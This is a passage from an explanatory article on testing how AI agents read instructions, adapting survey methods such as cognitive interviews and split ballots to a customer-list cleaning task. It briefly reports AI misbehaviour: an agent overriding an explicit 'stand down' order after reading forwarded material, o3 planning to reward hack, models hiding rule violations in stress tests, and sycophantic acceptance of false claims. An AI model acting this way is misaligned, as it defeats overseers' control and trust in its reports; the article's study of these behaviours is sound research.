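On the straightforward scenarios, answers were almost always right with all five methods. On the complicated ones, respondents were right 27% of the time when they got no explanations and 87% of the time when interviewers explained freely in their own words. Accuracy with the other three methods fell in between. Some of the questions were yes-or-no, and guessing gets half of those right, so a score of 27% suggests that respondents were applying a different reading rather than simply being confused.

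Schober and colleagues collected the data in two rounds, in 1996 and 1998, which weakens comparisons across all five methods. The main contrast, between 27% and 87%, avoids this problem because both figures come from the 1996 round.

The median interview lasted 3.41 minutes without explanations, between 7.4 and 7.9 minutes with the three intermediate methods, and 11.47 minutes when interviewers explained freely. Accuracy rose by about seven percentage points with each extra minute. Some of the time was wasted because interviewers who could volunteer explanations also gave them on straightforward scenarios, where nobody needed them.

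Explanations also had to address the right point. In 46 complicated cases, the interviewer gave accurate information from the definition, but none of it concerned the feature that made the case hard. Respondents got 15 of those cases right, or 33%, barely better than with no explanation. Lengthening an instruction to a model without addressing the point in doubt would probably help as little.

In a second, smaller study, 11 interviewers from the same facility called 21 respondents and worked as they ordinarily did. Answers were right in 98% of the straightforward cases and 36% of the complicated ones. The interviewers followed the script in most exchanges. When they departed from it in a complicated case, usually by asking a follow-up question that revealed what the definition covered, accuracy was 79%. The most experienced interviewers got the least accurate answers, though with only 11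 interviewers in the study, that may be chance.

Half of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't show how often real surveys go wrong. That rate depends on how many people's circumstances are like Pat's. The number varies from question to question, and Schober and colleagues point out that survey designers usually don't know it.

The same uncertainty affects anyone who tests a model. Suppose an agent had the accuracy of the respondents in the second study, and the manager tried it on lists in which 5% of the decisions were complicated. It would score

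0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 36% ≈ 95%

which looks like a competent agent that makes occasional slips. On a test with equal numbers of simple and complicated decisions, the same agent would score 67%. Neither total is as informative as the two separate figures, which show that the agent handles the work well and misses most of the cases where the meaning is in doubt. The manager should therefore build complicated cases on purpose, and report their results separately from those of the simple ones.

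### Four lists for testing the request

To build such cases, the manager first identifies different ways to read the instruction. Some can be found in the wording, since "duplicate", "customer", "remove" and "it" can each be read in more than one way, and others can be inferred from wrong files produced in earlier runs. The manager then looks for lists on which those readings lead to different results.

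Here are four invented lists of three rows each. The first two are simple and the last two are complicated mappings.

1. Three customers who have nothing in common.
2. Ana Ruiz twice, with every field identical, and one unrelated customer.
3. Two people called John Hale, a father and son, with the same postal address and different email addresses, and one unrelated customer.
4. Maria Chen and Maria Ortiz, with the same email address and different phone numbers and postal addresses, and one unrelated customer. She married and moved house.

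The agent sees only the rows, not the explanations about the family or the wedding. The table shows how many rows should remain under the key and under each of three other readings.

| List | Key: one row per email address | One row per name and postal address | Only identical rows are duplicates; keep one | Delete every row that shares an email address with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No overlap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
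| 2. Identical rows | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Father and son | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Marriage and move | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With only the simple lists, the manager couldn't tell the first three readings apart. List 3 alone wouldn't be enough either, because three of the four readings keep all three rows. Across the four lists, each reading produces a different pattern of row counts, so an agent that returns 3, 2, 2 and 3 rows is almost certainly matching by name and postal address.

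List 2 also shows that a case is simple only with respect to particular readings. Everybody agrees that the two identical rows are duplicates, but the readings of "remove" still lead to different results. Lists 1 and 3 can't test what "it" refers to when the agent follows the key, because the agent removes nothing and the cleaned file has the same contents as the original. Only lists 2 and 4 would reveal that the agent had sent sales the wrong file.

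Schober and colleagues paired every complicated scenario with a straightforward version without the difficulty, and the lists are paired the same way. List 3 is list 1 with a shared name and postal address added, and list 4 is list 2 with some of the matching details changed. An agent that handles list 2 but fails on list 4 can evidently open the file, delete a row and send the result, so the manager can look for the cause in how the agent decides what a duplicate is.

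Using only three rows helps at this stage because it leaves little room for careless matching. Once the manager knows which reading the agent uses, it makes sense to hide the same pairs in a list of several hundred rows and see whether the agent still applies that reading. The manager should also change the names and the order of the rows between runs, so the results don't depend on one set of details.

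### Whose meaning counts

The key records what the manager meant, but the wording of the request, its purpose and the developer's rules for the agent can all conflict. Suppose some customers on the list have closed their accounts. The instruction "remove the duplicate customers" doesn't cover them, but an offer for current customers is no use to them. Suppose also that the developer has told the agent never to delete a customer record.

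AI companies now publish rules for such cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its models, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantial edits would be too liberal.

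Askell and Carlsmith separate this immediate desire from the person's final goals and from what they call background desiderata, standards the person takes for granted and might never mention. A programmer who wants one bug fixed also wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. The programmer presumably also wants the program to stay in the same programming language. The model should look for the most plausible interpretation of all three, without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

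OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly tells models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. It also forbids them from pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, a model helping someone with a difficult colleague can suggest what to say, but must never message the colleague on its own. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as how models should behave towards teenagers.

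Under both companies' rules, the agent should leave the rows for closed accounts in place and mention them to the manager. An agent that deletes them has misread the request by interpreting it too liberally, even if the manager turns out to be pleased.

The developer's ban on deleting records is different because it doesn't change what the manager meant. OpenAI gives a developer's instructions more authority than a user's. In one of its examples, a developer has set up a model as a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The model should give another hint, even though it has interpreted the student's request correctly, because the developer's instruction takes priority.

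To someone who sees only the student's request, that looks as if the agent ignored it. The key should therefore list what the agent may do separately from what the manager meant. If the agent moves the extra rows to an archive because the developer has forbidden deletion, the manager should score it as having read the request correctly.

OpenAI's rules on side effects create a similar problem for scoring. In one example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted. The approved response offers to archive them, so that the user can get them back, and shows the user which newsletters the agent would cancel before it cancels any. The response that starts deleting is marked as a violation, although the user asked for exactly that. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while keeping side effects under control. A manager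 who scores only the final file would count the cautious agent as a failure, so the key should specify in advance how to treat an offer or a question. Askell and Carlsmith, however, count checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith write that training is difficult and Claude's behaviour may fall short. The documents help the manager decide what should count as a correct reading, but only a test will show how a particular model reads an instruction.

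OpenAI's category of "misaligned goals" includes both misalignment itself and misunderstandings, such as a model deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI puts mistakes made after understanding the task in a separate category. This separates misreading from capability error but groups misreading with disregard, whereas Christiano's definition of alignment keeps those two apart.

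### When the person doesn't know what the task requires

A key based on what the manager meant can be wrong or incomplete if the manager doesn't fully understand the task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* that an agent should aim for the outcome that meets the task's requirements, including those the user isn't yet aware of. They call this ability outcome alignment.

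In their leading example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. They set five requirements for each task before any run, and a computer checks whether the agent's work meets them. The first instruction comes from a simulated user with a partial and sometimes mistaken view of the problem. It covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest. The agent can discover the other requirements from the files, from past records or by running experiments. When the agent's work fails, the simulated user sees one practical consequence,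 such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction.

They compared three conditions. In the "literal" condition, the agent is told to treat the instruction as a complete specification. In the "partial" condition, it gets the same instruction but is told to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate. In the "full" condition, it gets all five requirements. For four of the models, the table shows the share of tasks in which each model met every requirement.

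| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, after up to four deliveries | Full, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3% | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3% | 22% | 59% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9% | 11% | 31% | 78% |

The eight strongest models in the study, none of which was from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 series, lost between 53 and 67 percentage points when given the partial instruction instead of the full one. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence raised the average share of requirements met on the first delivery by 16 to 34 points over the literal condition. Anyone comparing how two models read a request should therefore give both the same general instructions about how to interpret requests.

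The loss of 53 to 67 points is not a misreading rate, because the full instruction contains facts that the partial one lacks. The comparison repeats the spelled-out test but changes far more than the wording. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements in 72. In 25 runs the agent made up a rule in place of one that the project documented, and in 21 its own test run showed the violation but it never fixed it. In another 10 it carried out the user's mistaken idea although the records contradicted it. In most of these runs the agent seems to have understood the request well enough but investigated badly, which makes the failures mainly capability errors.

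The shop owner would certainly have said no if anyone had asked whether customers should pay twice. In that sense "charge each order once" was part of what the owner meant, and Askell and Carlsmith would presumably call it a background standard. The owner didn't know that a second attempt would break it. A workable rule for the key is to include any requirement that the person would have confirmed at once when they wrote the request. A requirement that they could accept only after learning something new about the project belongs on a separate list of wanted outcomes, which an agent can fail to meet without having misread anything.

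Liu and colleagues also found that in 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Their annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the conversation up to that point. That figure may be too high, because the annotators knew what the user went on to ask for, and a requirement tends to look obvious in hindsight.

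In their design, human reviewers checked that an agent could infer each requirement from the available evidence, and that the evidence pointed to a single correct behaviour. This check is worth copying for any key. By this standard, list 4 is a fair test only if last month's cleaned list is in the folder and contains a similar case. Otherwise, even a careful agent could not infer that the two Marias are one customer.

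### Giving the same request to people

Even with a fair key, a wrong result on list 4 doesn't show whether the agent or the request is at fault. The manager can find out by giving people the same request and files. Researchers have often skipped this step and relied on assumptions about what people would do.

In a 2022 study, Webson and Pavlick gave language models pairs of sentences and tested whether the models could tell if the second followed from the first. The models did about equally well when the instruction asked for this judgment, when it asked for something else, and when it was an irrelevant sentence. Webson and Pavlick assumed people would do much better with the proper instruction, and doubted that models used instructions as people do.

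Webson, Loo and colleagues then tested the assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). They collected 597 responses from paid online workers to 194 combinations of sentences and instructions, and gave the same items to four models. Each person saw only one test item, followed by four that checked whether they could do the tasks. When the instruction asked for something else, such as whether the sentences had the same meaning, the researchers chose sentences for which the two tasks had opposite answers, so the answer showed which task the person or model was doing, much as the row counts do for the customer lists.

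The figures below are the median shares of answers that were correct for the original task, whether or not the instruction asked for that task. In the second row, a low figure means people or models followed the instruction.

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the second sentence follows | 78% | 92% | 92% |
| Asks for something else | 27% | 30% | 80% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 76% | 71% | 54% |
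| None | 73% | 67% | 50% |

People followed the instruction when it asked for a different task, and of the four models only GPT-4 behaved similarly. But when given an irrelevant sentence, people did the original task almost as well as when asked to do it. The earlier study had treated the same behaviour in models as a sign that they didn't understand instructions. The newer study's figures are weak evidence about current systems, because its models are now old and it used only one main task, which people may do by default, but its warning against assuming how people will behave still applies.

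A human baseline measures how clear the wording is, while the answer key still defines what is correct. In the survey experiment, respondents who got no explanations were wrong in most of the complicated cases, so a model that gave Pat several jobs might well be reading the question as most people do without an explanation. OpenAI asks its models to assume, when a request is ambiguous, that the user has goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", and the baseline is also a way to estimate those goals.

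For the customer list, the manager could ask 20 office workers who haven't seen the key to carry out the request on the four lists. They should have the same folder as the agent, including last month's list, and the same chance to ask questions. Their results on lists 1 and 2 show whether they are paying attention.

If 18 of the 20 readers keep both John Hales and the agent deletes one, the request was clear enough for ordinary readers, and the agent's reading is the likely problem. If 16 of the 20 keep both Marias, most readers probably don't find the manager's email rule in the request, though with so few people the true share could be from about 58% to 92%. An agent that keeps both Marias has still misread the request according to the key, but the manager should start by changing the wording.

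## Asking the model what it took the instruction to mean

The four lists only distinguish readings that the manager has already thought of. An agent that leaves 3, 2, 2 and 2 rows matches none of the columns in the table, and the manager may not be able to work out its rule from the counts alone. The obvious next step is to ask the agent how it read the instruction. Survey researchers ask people similar questions in cognitive interviews, and they have learned a good deal about how such questions go wrong.

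### What a cognitive interviewer asks

Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe two procedures, which most interviewers combine. In thinking aloud, respondents say whatever they are thinking while they answer, and the interviewer does little more than encourage them. This can reveal unexpected problems, but many people find it unnatural. In probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions about how the respondent understood the question or reached the answer. Probing is easier for respondents and inexperienced interviewers, but an interviewer who looks for a particular problem may seem to find it even when it isn't there.

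Interviewers most often probe by asking respondents to paraphrase the question, say what a term in it means, or explain how they arrived at their answer. They also use vignettes, short invented cases that test respondents' understanding without asking them to describe it. In one census study, respondents had to say where the form should list a live-in housekeeper who spent weekends with her own family. Under the instructions, the correct answer was with her employers, and only 36% of respondents gave it.

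All of this assumes that answering a question leaves traces in working memory, and that people can put those traces into words without distorting them much. *Evaluating survey questions*, a comparison of testing methods, attributes this assumption to Herbert Simon's work. It is far from clear that anything similar holds for a model.

### A script for the customer list

The table shows a proposed interview for the manager's agent, next to the kind of probe it adapts.

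| Probe | Put to a person | Put to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How would you put that question in your own words?" | "Describe the job in your own words, and say what the file you send will contain." |
| Meaning of a term | "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" | "What makes two rows the same customer?" |
| How the answer came about | "How did you arrive at your answer?" | "How did you decide which rows to delete?" |
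| Confidence | "How sure are you of your answer?" | "Which rows were you least sure about?" |
| Vignette | Where should the form list the housekeeper? | "Two rows share an email address, but the surnames and postal addresses differ. What would you do with them?" |

A paraphrase is only useful if it goes beyond the original wording. If the agent replies that it will remove the duplicate customers and send the list to sales, it has repeated every ambiguity in the request, so the script also includes a question about what the file will contain. The answer "only customers who appeared once" confirms that the agent took the instruction to mean deleting both copies of a duplicated record, while "one row for each customer" rules out that reading.

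The vignette goes last because it draws attention to email addresses, which the agent may not have considered before. None of the other questions mentions a possible reading of the instruction. Whoever scores the answers against the key should not know what the agent did with the file, since knowing could bias how they interpret a vague answer.

### Before or after, and in which conversation

If the manager asks for a paraphrase before the work starts, the answer becomes part of the text the agent works from. The agent may then stick to a reading it would otherwise have drifted away from, or notice a problem it would have missed. This may well improve the work, but the manager is no longer testing how the agent handles the request without a paraphrase. Survey researchers have a similar worry about probing after every question, because the probes can change how people answer later questions.

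Questions asked afterwards can't affect the work, but by then the agent can see the rows it deleted and produce a reason that fits them. It may also defend what it did. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. The tendency shrank greatly when the researchers told it the answer came from another model.

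*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) includes a real debriefing of this kind. An agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one to stand down on installing a certain tool. After reading some forwarded material, it acted against the specific instruction. Its answer in the debriefing was that the size of the benefits "surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". Like o3's answers about its plan to reward hack, this suggests that the agent disregarded the instruction rather than misread it, but it is weak evidence of why the agent went ahead.

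If the question is asked in a fresh session that contains only the request, it can't influence the work, and the model has no earlier work to justify. However, the model hasn't opened the file in that session, so it may not have considered a question that the original run had to settle when it reached an awkward row.

Developers can avoid part of this problem with a model, though not with a person, by copying the conversation, as Anthropic did when it restarted its models partway through recorded runs. The manager could pause the agent just before its first deletion, question a copy, and then let the original continue. The copy has read the same file and written the same notes. This is the closest anyone can come to interviewing the agent in the middle of the job without disturbing its work, though the copy is still responding to a question that the original never received.

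The remaining choice is between open questions and fixed options. Open questions can reveal a rule that the manager never imagined, but answers to fixed options are easier to count. The National Center for Health Statistics has used both, first running cognitive interviews and then using them to write closed questions for a web survey. The same order makes sense here, with perhaps 20 copies of the model answering open questions and then several hundred choosing from the readings those answers reveal.

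### Questions that suggest their own answer

A directive probe, such as "Did you match the rows by email address?", proposes one reading and asks for a yes or no. It is quick and easy to score. *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (Conrad, Davis and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such probes mislead.

The researchers ran their experiment inside the pretest of a US health survey, with 45 questions on topics such as family, gender roles and values. They analysed 67 interviews, some in English and some in Spanish. For each question, they devised an interpretation that respondents were unlikely to think of on their own. One question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions rather than their relatives'. In 41 of the interviews, interviewers then asked whether the respondent had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers. In the other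 26, they asked an open-ended question about who the respondent had pictured doing the judging.

The figures below are the average shares of probes that drew each response.

| Response | Directive probe | Open probe |
|---|---|---|
| The unlikely reading and no other | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| The unlikely reading together with another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| A different reading | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| A plain "no" | 41.6% | Not applicable |

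Respondents fully or partly accepted 45.2% of the unlikely readings that interviewers proposed to them. When asked openly, they gave the unlikely reading on its own less than a tenth of the time. Including answers that mixed it with another reading raises the open figure to 22.8%, about half the rate for proposed readings. The comparison without mixed answers is probably fairer, because many of the interviewers' proposals asked whether the respondent had thought *only* of the unlikely reading. The open figures may also be too high, because interviewers could read out a list that included the unlikely reading when a respondent struggled to answer.

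Nearly all of the effect came from people without a bachelor's degree, who accepted 53% of the proposed readings and volunteered 21%. Graduates accepted 31% and volunteered 26%. Conrad and colleagues had also expected politeness to play a part, but the pattern across ethnic groups didn't support that. They think people agree mainly because it takes less effort than describing what they had in mind. The sample was small, and nobody recorded which interviewer conducted which interview, so differences between interviewers may have contributed.

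Conrad and colleagues still find directive probes useful for confirming something a respondent has already said or implied. If the agent has written that it "combined rows for the same inbox", the manager can reasonably ask whether that means the same email address.

### Do models say yes too easily?

A model may tend to agree because of its training, though it has no obvious reason to save effort as a tired respondent does. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the training can strengthen a habit of agreeing, usually called sycophancy. A sycophantic model might accept a reading because the user seems to believe it.

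*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the nearest direct test. For each pair of replies, fifteen models chose the better one and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply and asked them to elaborate. Nine models went along with the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 first called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same reply as focused and clear after Wu told it that it had chosen that reply.

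Most models only had to reread their written reasons to reject a false statement about their choice. When Wu let them state a choice without giving reasons, acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all of them. Open pressure worked far better than false statements. When Wu described the choice correctly but pushed the models to change it, they did so in a median of 91.4% of cases.

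The models were judging quality rather than interpreting an instruction, and none of the fifteen is among the strongest current models. But the results suggest when a directive probe is most dangerous. An agent that deletes rows without writing down a rule resembles the models that gave no reasons. Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their preference had been weak, and an agent's reading is presumably weakest when the mapping is complicated.

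Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about yes-or-no questions, that models lean towards "no" whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as whether a clause was valid or void. Other forms asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, turning the neutral question into a yes-or-no question made answers equivalent to the second option, such as "void", between 31% and 203% more common.

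Braun's own counts make this doubtful. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its yes answers to the two forms should add up to the number of questions, which was 3,394 in English. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes 1,289 times to one form and 3,125 times to the other, a total of 4,414, so it must have answered yes to both forms of at least 1,020 questions, or 30%. The same calculation gives minimums of 20% to 28% for three other models. Only GPT-4o's yes answers did not exceed the number of questions. Confusion over the double negative may explain some of this. The apparent lean towards "no" could also come from the neutral form, which always listed the same option first and may have led models to choose it too often.

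The evidence doesn't show that models generally tend to answer yes or generally tend to answer no, so the manager can check the copies directly. Half can be asked whether they matched rows by email address, and the other half whether they matched by name and postal address. If most copies in both halves say yes, their answers don't show which method they used.

### Choosing from a list of readings

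Fixed options avoid the yes-or-no form but create other problems, one of which Yang and colleagues encountered with their multiple-choice check. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 6,629 factual questions from six existing collections. For each question, each model chose six times among the intended task, a similar "contrast" task and "none of these", with the wording and order of the options varied. Any choice other than the intended task counted as an error. The model answered the actual question in a separate call.

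The overall error rate ranged from 1.7% to 10.7% across models. The table shows how much the errors depended on the intended task's position in the list.

| Model | All probes | Intended task first | Intended task second | Intended task last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
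| Nemotron-3 Nano | 10.7% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 24.5% |

Nemotron has by far the highest error rate, but most of the excess comes from avoiding the last option rather than misreading the instruction. On probes that list the intended task first or second, error rates range from 1.5% to 5.5%, and Mistral's is the highest. Shuffling the options spread this bias evenly across the questions but did not remove it from Nemotron's score. A manager who uses fixed options should look at the results for each position separately before comparing models.

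Yang and colleagues also tested whether errors could be predicted from the wording alone. They showed a judge model only the message and had it rate how ambiguous the message was. Its ratings predicted errors with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.552, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with an error gets a higher ambiguity rating than a randomly chosen case without one.

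A predictor trained on the five models' past probe errors did better, at 0.732. The study then used such predictions to guide the rewriting of messages. The judge's poor result is a good reason to test an instruction on the model that will receive it rather than rely on another model's opinion of the wording. But the questions were short and mostly clear, and a judge might do better with a request as loose as the manager's.

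In 56.4% of cases, the model identified the intended task but still answered the question incorrectly, mostly because the questions were hard. In another 1.4%, it picked the wrong task but answered correctly. These cases make up nearly a third of all the probe errors. The model may have been lucky in some of them, and in others it may have misread the probe's list of options but understood the actual question.

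### Does the answer describe the reading that guided the work?

The main objection to the method is that the reading a model picks when asked may differ from the one it acts on. Yang and colleagues ran several checks on how closely the two are related.

In one check, four of the models answered 1,658 questions, and a judge decided from each answer which task the model had carried out. The probes' average error rate was 3.4% when the answer fitted the intended task and 12.7% when it fitted the contrast task. The probes therefore carry some information about behaviour, though the AUROC was only 0.63.

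In a stricter check, Yang and colleagues had all five models choose an operation in a fixed interface, such as returning either the identifier of a table row or the kind of thing the row described. For each of the 449 usable cases, they squared the difference between the share of six probes that had picked the contrast task and what the model did. On average, the probes predicted behaviour slightly worse than assuming the model would always do the intended task.

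High agreement between answers and actions can therefore mean very little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the manager's runs keep one row per customer, and that 90% of the questioned copies say that this is what they will do. Even if the answers had no connection with the actions, the two would agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the runs. The manager learns more from the exceptions. If the copies that describe deleting both rows come from the same runs that go on to delete both, the answers are tracking something real.

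People are also unreliable on this point. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu recounts, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings. Position can steer a model too, as Nemotron's trouble with the last option shows, and a model's explanation of such a choice might be no more accurate.

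A model may also make up its account only when someone asks for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When nothing in the conversation recorded a choice and the researchers later asked for it, the answers were spread over all ten. When the conversation did contain a particular secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Similarly, an agent that wrote its matching rule in its notes has a record to report from, but one that wrote nothing may make up a rule when asked.

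The comparison isn't exact, because an interpretation can shape how an agent treats each row without appearing in its notes. The manager can get some idea of whether this is happening by copying the agent many times at the same point in the run and asking each copy the same question. If the copies give many different rules, the agent had probably not settled on one. If they all give the same rule, the agent may have settled on it, or the model may have a standard answer to that question.

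### How well models report on themselves

Research on whether models can report their own internal processing has produced mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey describes a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, which did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' internal probabilities.

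Other studies alter a model's internal state and test whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injects the internal pattern for a concept and concludes that models can report it accurately but do so inconsistently. Wu puts the success rate at only 20% for the best models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds that such reports can depend causally on the altered state, because interfering with certain internal components changed them.

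Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the positive conclusions go too far. In one type of earlier experiment, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well or better. They also repeated the injection test with an extra condition, in which nothing was injected but the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often misidentified this as an injection. The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify what it was.

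*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight smaller models and found that their direct reports of what had happened in their own computation carried no information. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer, that nothing had changed, in all 94 scorable trials with an intervention and all 96 without one. But its stated confidence, like that of one other model, predicted slightly better than chance whether a report was right.

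None of these experiments involves asking a model to report what it took an instruction to mean, which may be easier than detecting an injected pattern. The manager also only needs to know whether the agent's answer helps to predict its behaviour, not whether the agent looked inward or worked out the answer as an outsider would. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations in a similar way. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will do on a related one. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction.

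This method is easy to adapt to the customer list. Two colleagues see how the agent handled list 2, but only the first reads its explanation. Both then predict how many rows the agent will leave in lists 3 and 4. If the agent has explained that customers are the same when their email addresses match, the first colleague should predict 3 rows for list 3 and 2 rows for list 4. If the agent instead leaves 2 rows in list 3 and 3 rows in list 4, its explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

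OpenAI has trained models to produce a different kind of report, called a confession. After finishing a task, the model states how well it complied with its explicit and implicit instructions, and whether it cut corners. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, models broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time in stress tests. Confessions are useful for detecting when a model disregards an instruction, but they do little to detect misreadings, because an agent that thinks "remove the duplicates" means deleting every copy will honestly report that it did as told. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion, which is consistent with this limit.

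### Interviewing many runs

Cognitive interviews with people usually come in rounds of 5 to 15, because each one takes about an hour of a trained interviewer's time. *Automated Cognitive Debriefing* (Hinck, Ilavarasan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of a procedure that removes this limit by using a chatbot as the interviewer. Respondents answer a survey as usual, and the chatbot then interviews them about one of the questions. The software groups the transcripts into distinct interpretations, with examples of each. The researchers rewrite the question so that everyone can be expected to read it the same way if there are only a few interpretations, or split it into several questions if there are many, and then run the procedure again.

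Hinck and colleagues tried this method on 211 people with one of the most common questions in political science, which asks whether respondents think of themselves as Republican, Democrat, independent or something else. Researchers mean it as a question about identity. Many respondents took it to be about their beliefs, and others about what they do, such as how they had registered to vote. The researchers counted 175 references to beliefs and 84 to behaviour. Since one person can make several references, the counts don't measure how many people held each reading.

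Most of this procedure could carry over to models. An automated interviewer could use the script to question 200 copies of the agent's runs, and a second program could group the answers without access to the key. The manager would then look for differences between models, lists, or runs that did and didn't open last month's file, much as Hinck and colleagues look for differences between kinds of respondents.

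Two hundred runs of one model are closer to one respondent interviewed 200 times than to 200 respondents, so they don't show how another model would read the request. The interviewer could also lead the agent toward an answer. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), chatbots questioned 1,800 people and sorted their answers into categories during the conversation. The chatbots assigned slightly too many answers to some categories because people tended to go along with their suggestions. An interviewer for models should keep to open questions, and the grouping of answers shouldn't depend on the agent's agreement.

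A survey researcher often can't check an answer against the facts, but the manager can compare every interview with the file that the same run produced. Suppose the agent that left 3, 2, 2 and 2 rows explains that two rows are the same customer if they share either an email address or both a name and postal address. That rule fits all four counts, but the agent may have made it up afterwards to fit them.

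A fifth list, of three rows, can test whether the agent follows the rule it described. The first row shares an email address with the second, and the second shares a name and postal address with the third, but the first and third have nothing in common. Matching by email address alone leaves two rows, and so does matching by name and postal address alone. An agent that follows the rule it described, and links the first and third rows through the second, will leave one.

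## Varying the wording and measuring what changes

The manager can change the wording of a request and check whether the result changes, which, unlike an interview, doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own behaviour. Survey researchers call the equivalent test a split ballot. They randomly divide a sample into halves, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording.

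In *More on the value of split ballots*, Fowler (2004) argues that researchers need this test even after cognitive interviews, because interviews can reveal a problem with a question but not how much it affects the answers. In one telephone survey, interviewers asked half of the respondents whether they had ever had at least 12 drinks in any one year, and the other half whether they had ever averaged more than one drink a month. Apart from people who had exactly 12, the same people should say yes to both. But 71% said yes to the first version and 53% to the second. Fowler thinks some people took the second to require a drink in every single month. With fewer than 80 people per version, the true gap could be from about 3 to 33 points.

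The effects of changing a question's wording are hard to predict. Adding examples such as scrubbing floors to a question about strenuous tasks at home raised the average number of days reported from 2.7 to 4.7, but adding examples of dental specialists to a question about dental visits made no difference. Fowler doubts that even an expert could have reliably predicted both results.

A difference in results between two versions doesn't show which version is better. When interviewers split a question about injuries caused by the respondent's own driving into three shorter ones, the share reporting such an injury fell from 8% to 2%. Fowler trusts the lower figure because earlier testing had shown that people overlooked parts of the long question. The manager can tell which version is better more easily, by comparing each result with the written key.

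Survey researchers need two groups because answering one version of a question can affect how a person answers the other. The manager can give the same model every wording many times, as long as each run starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The manager should run the wordings in mixed order instead of finishing one before starting the next, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

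### Two comparisons

In January 2019, Pew Research Center asked a random half of its respondents about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about the availability of "good" jobs. The answers differed, which was desirable in this case because the two questions were about different things. Identical answers might have meant that people were overlooking the word "good".

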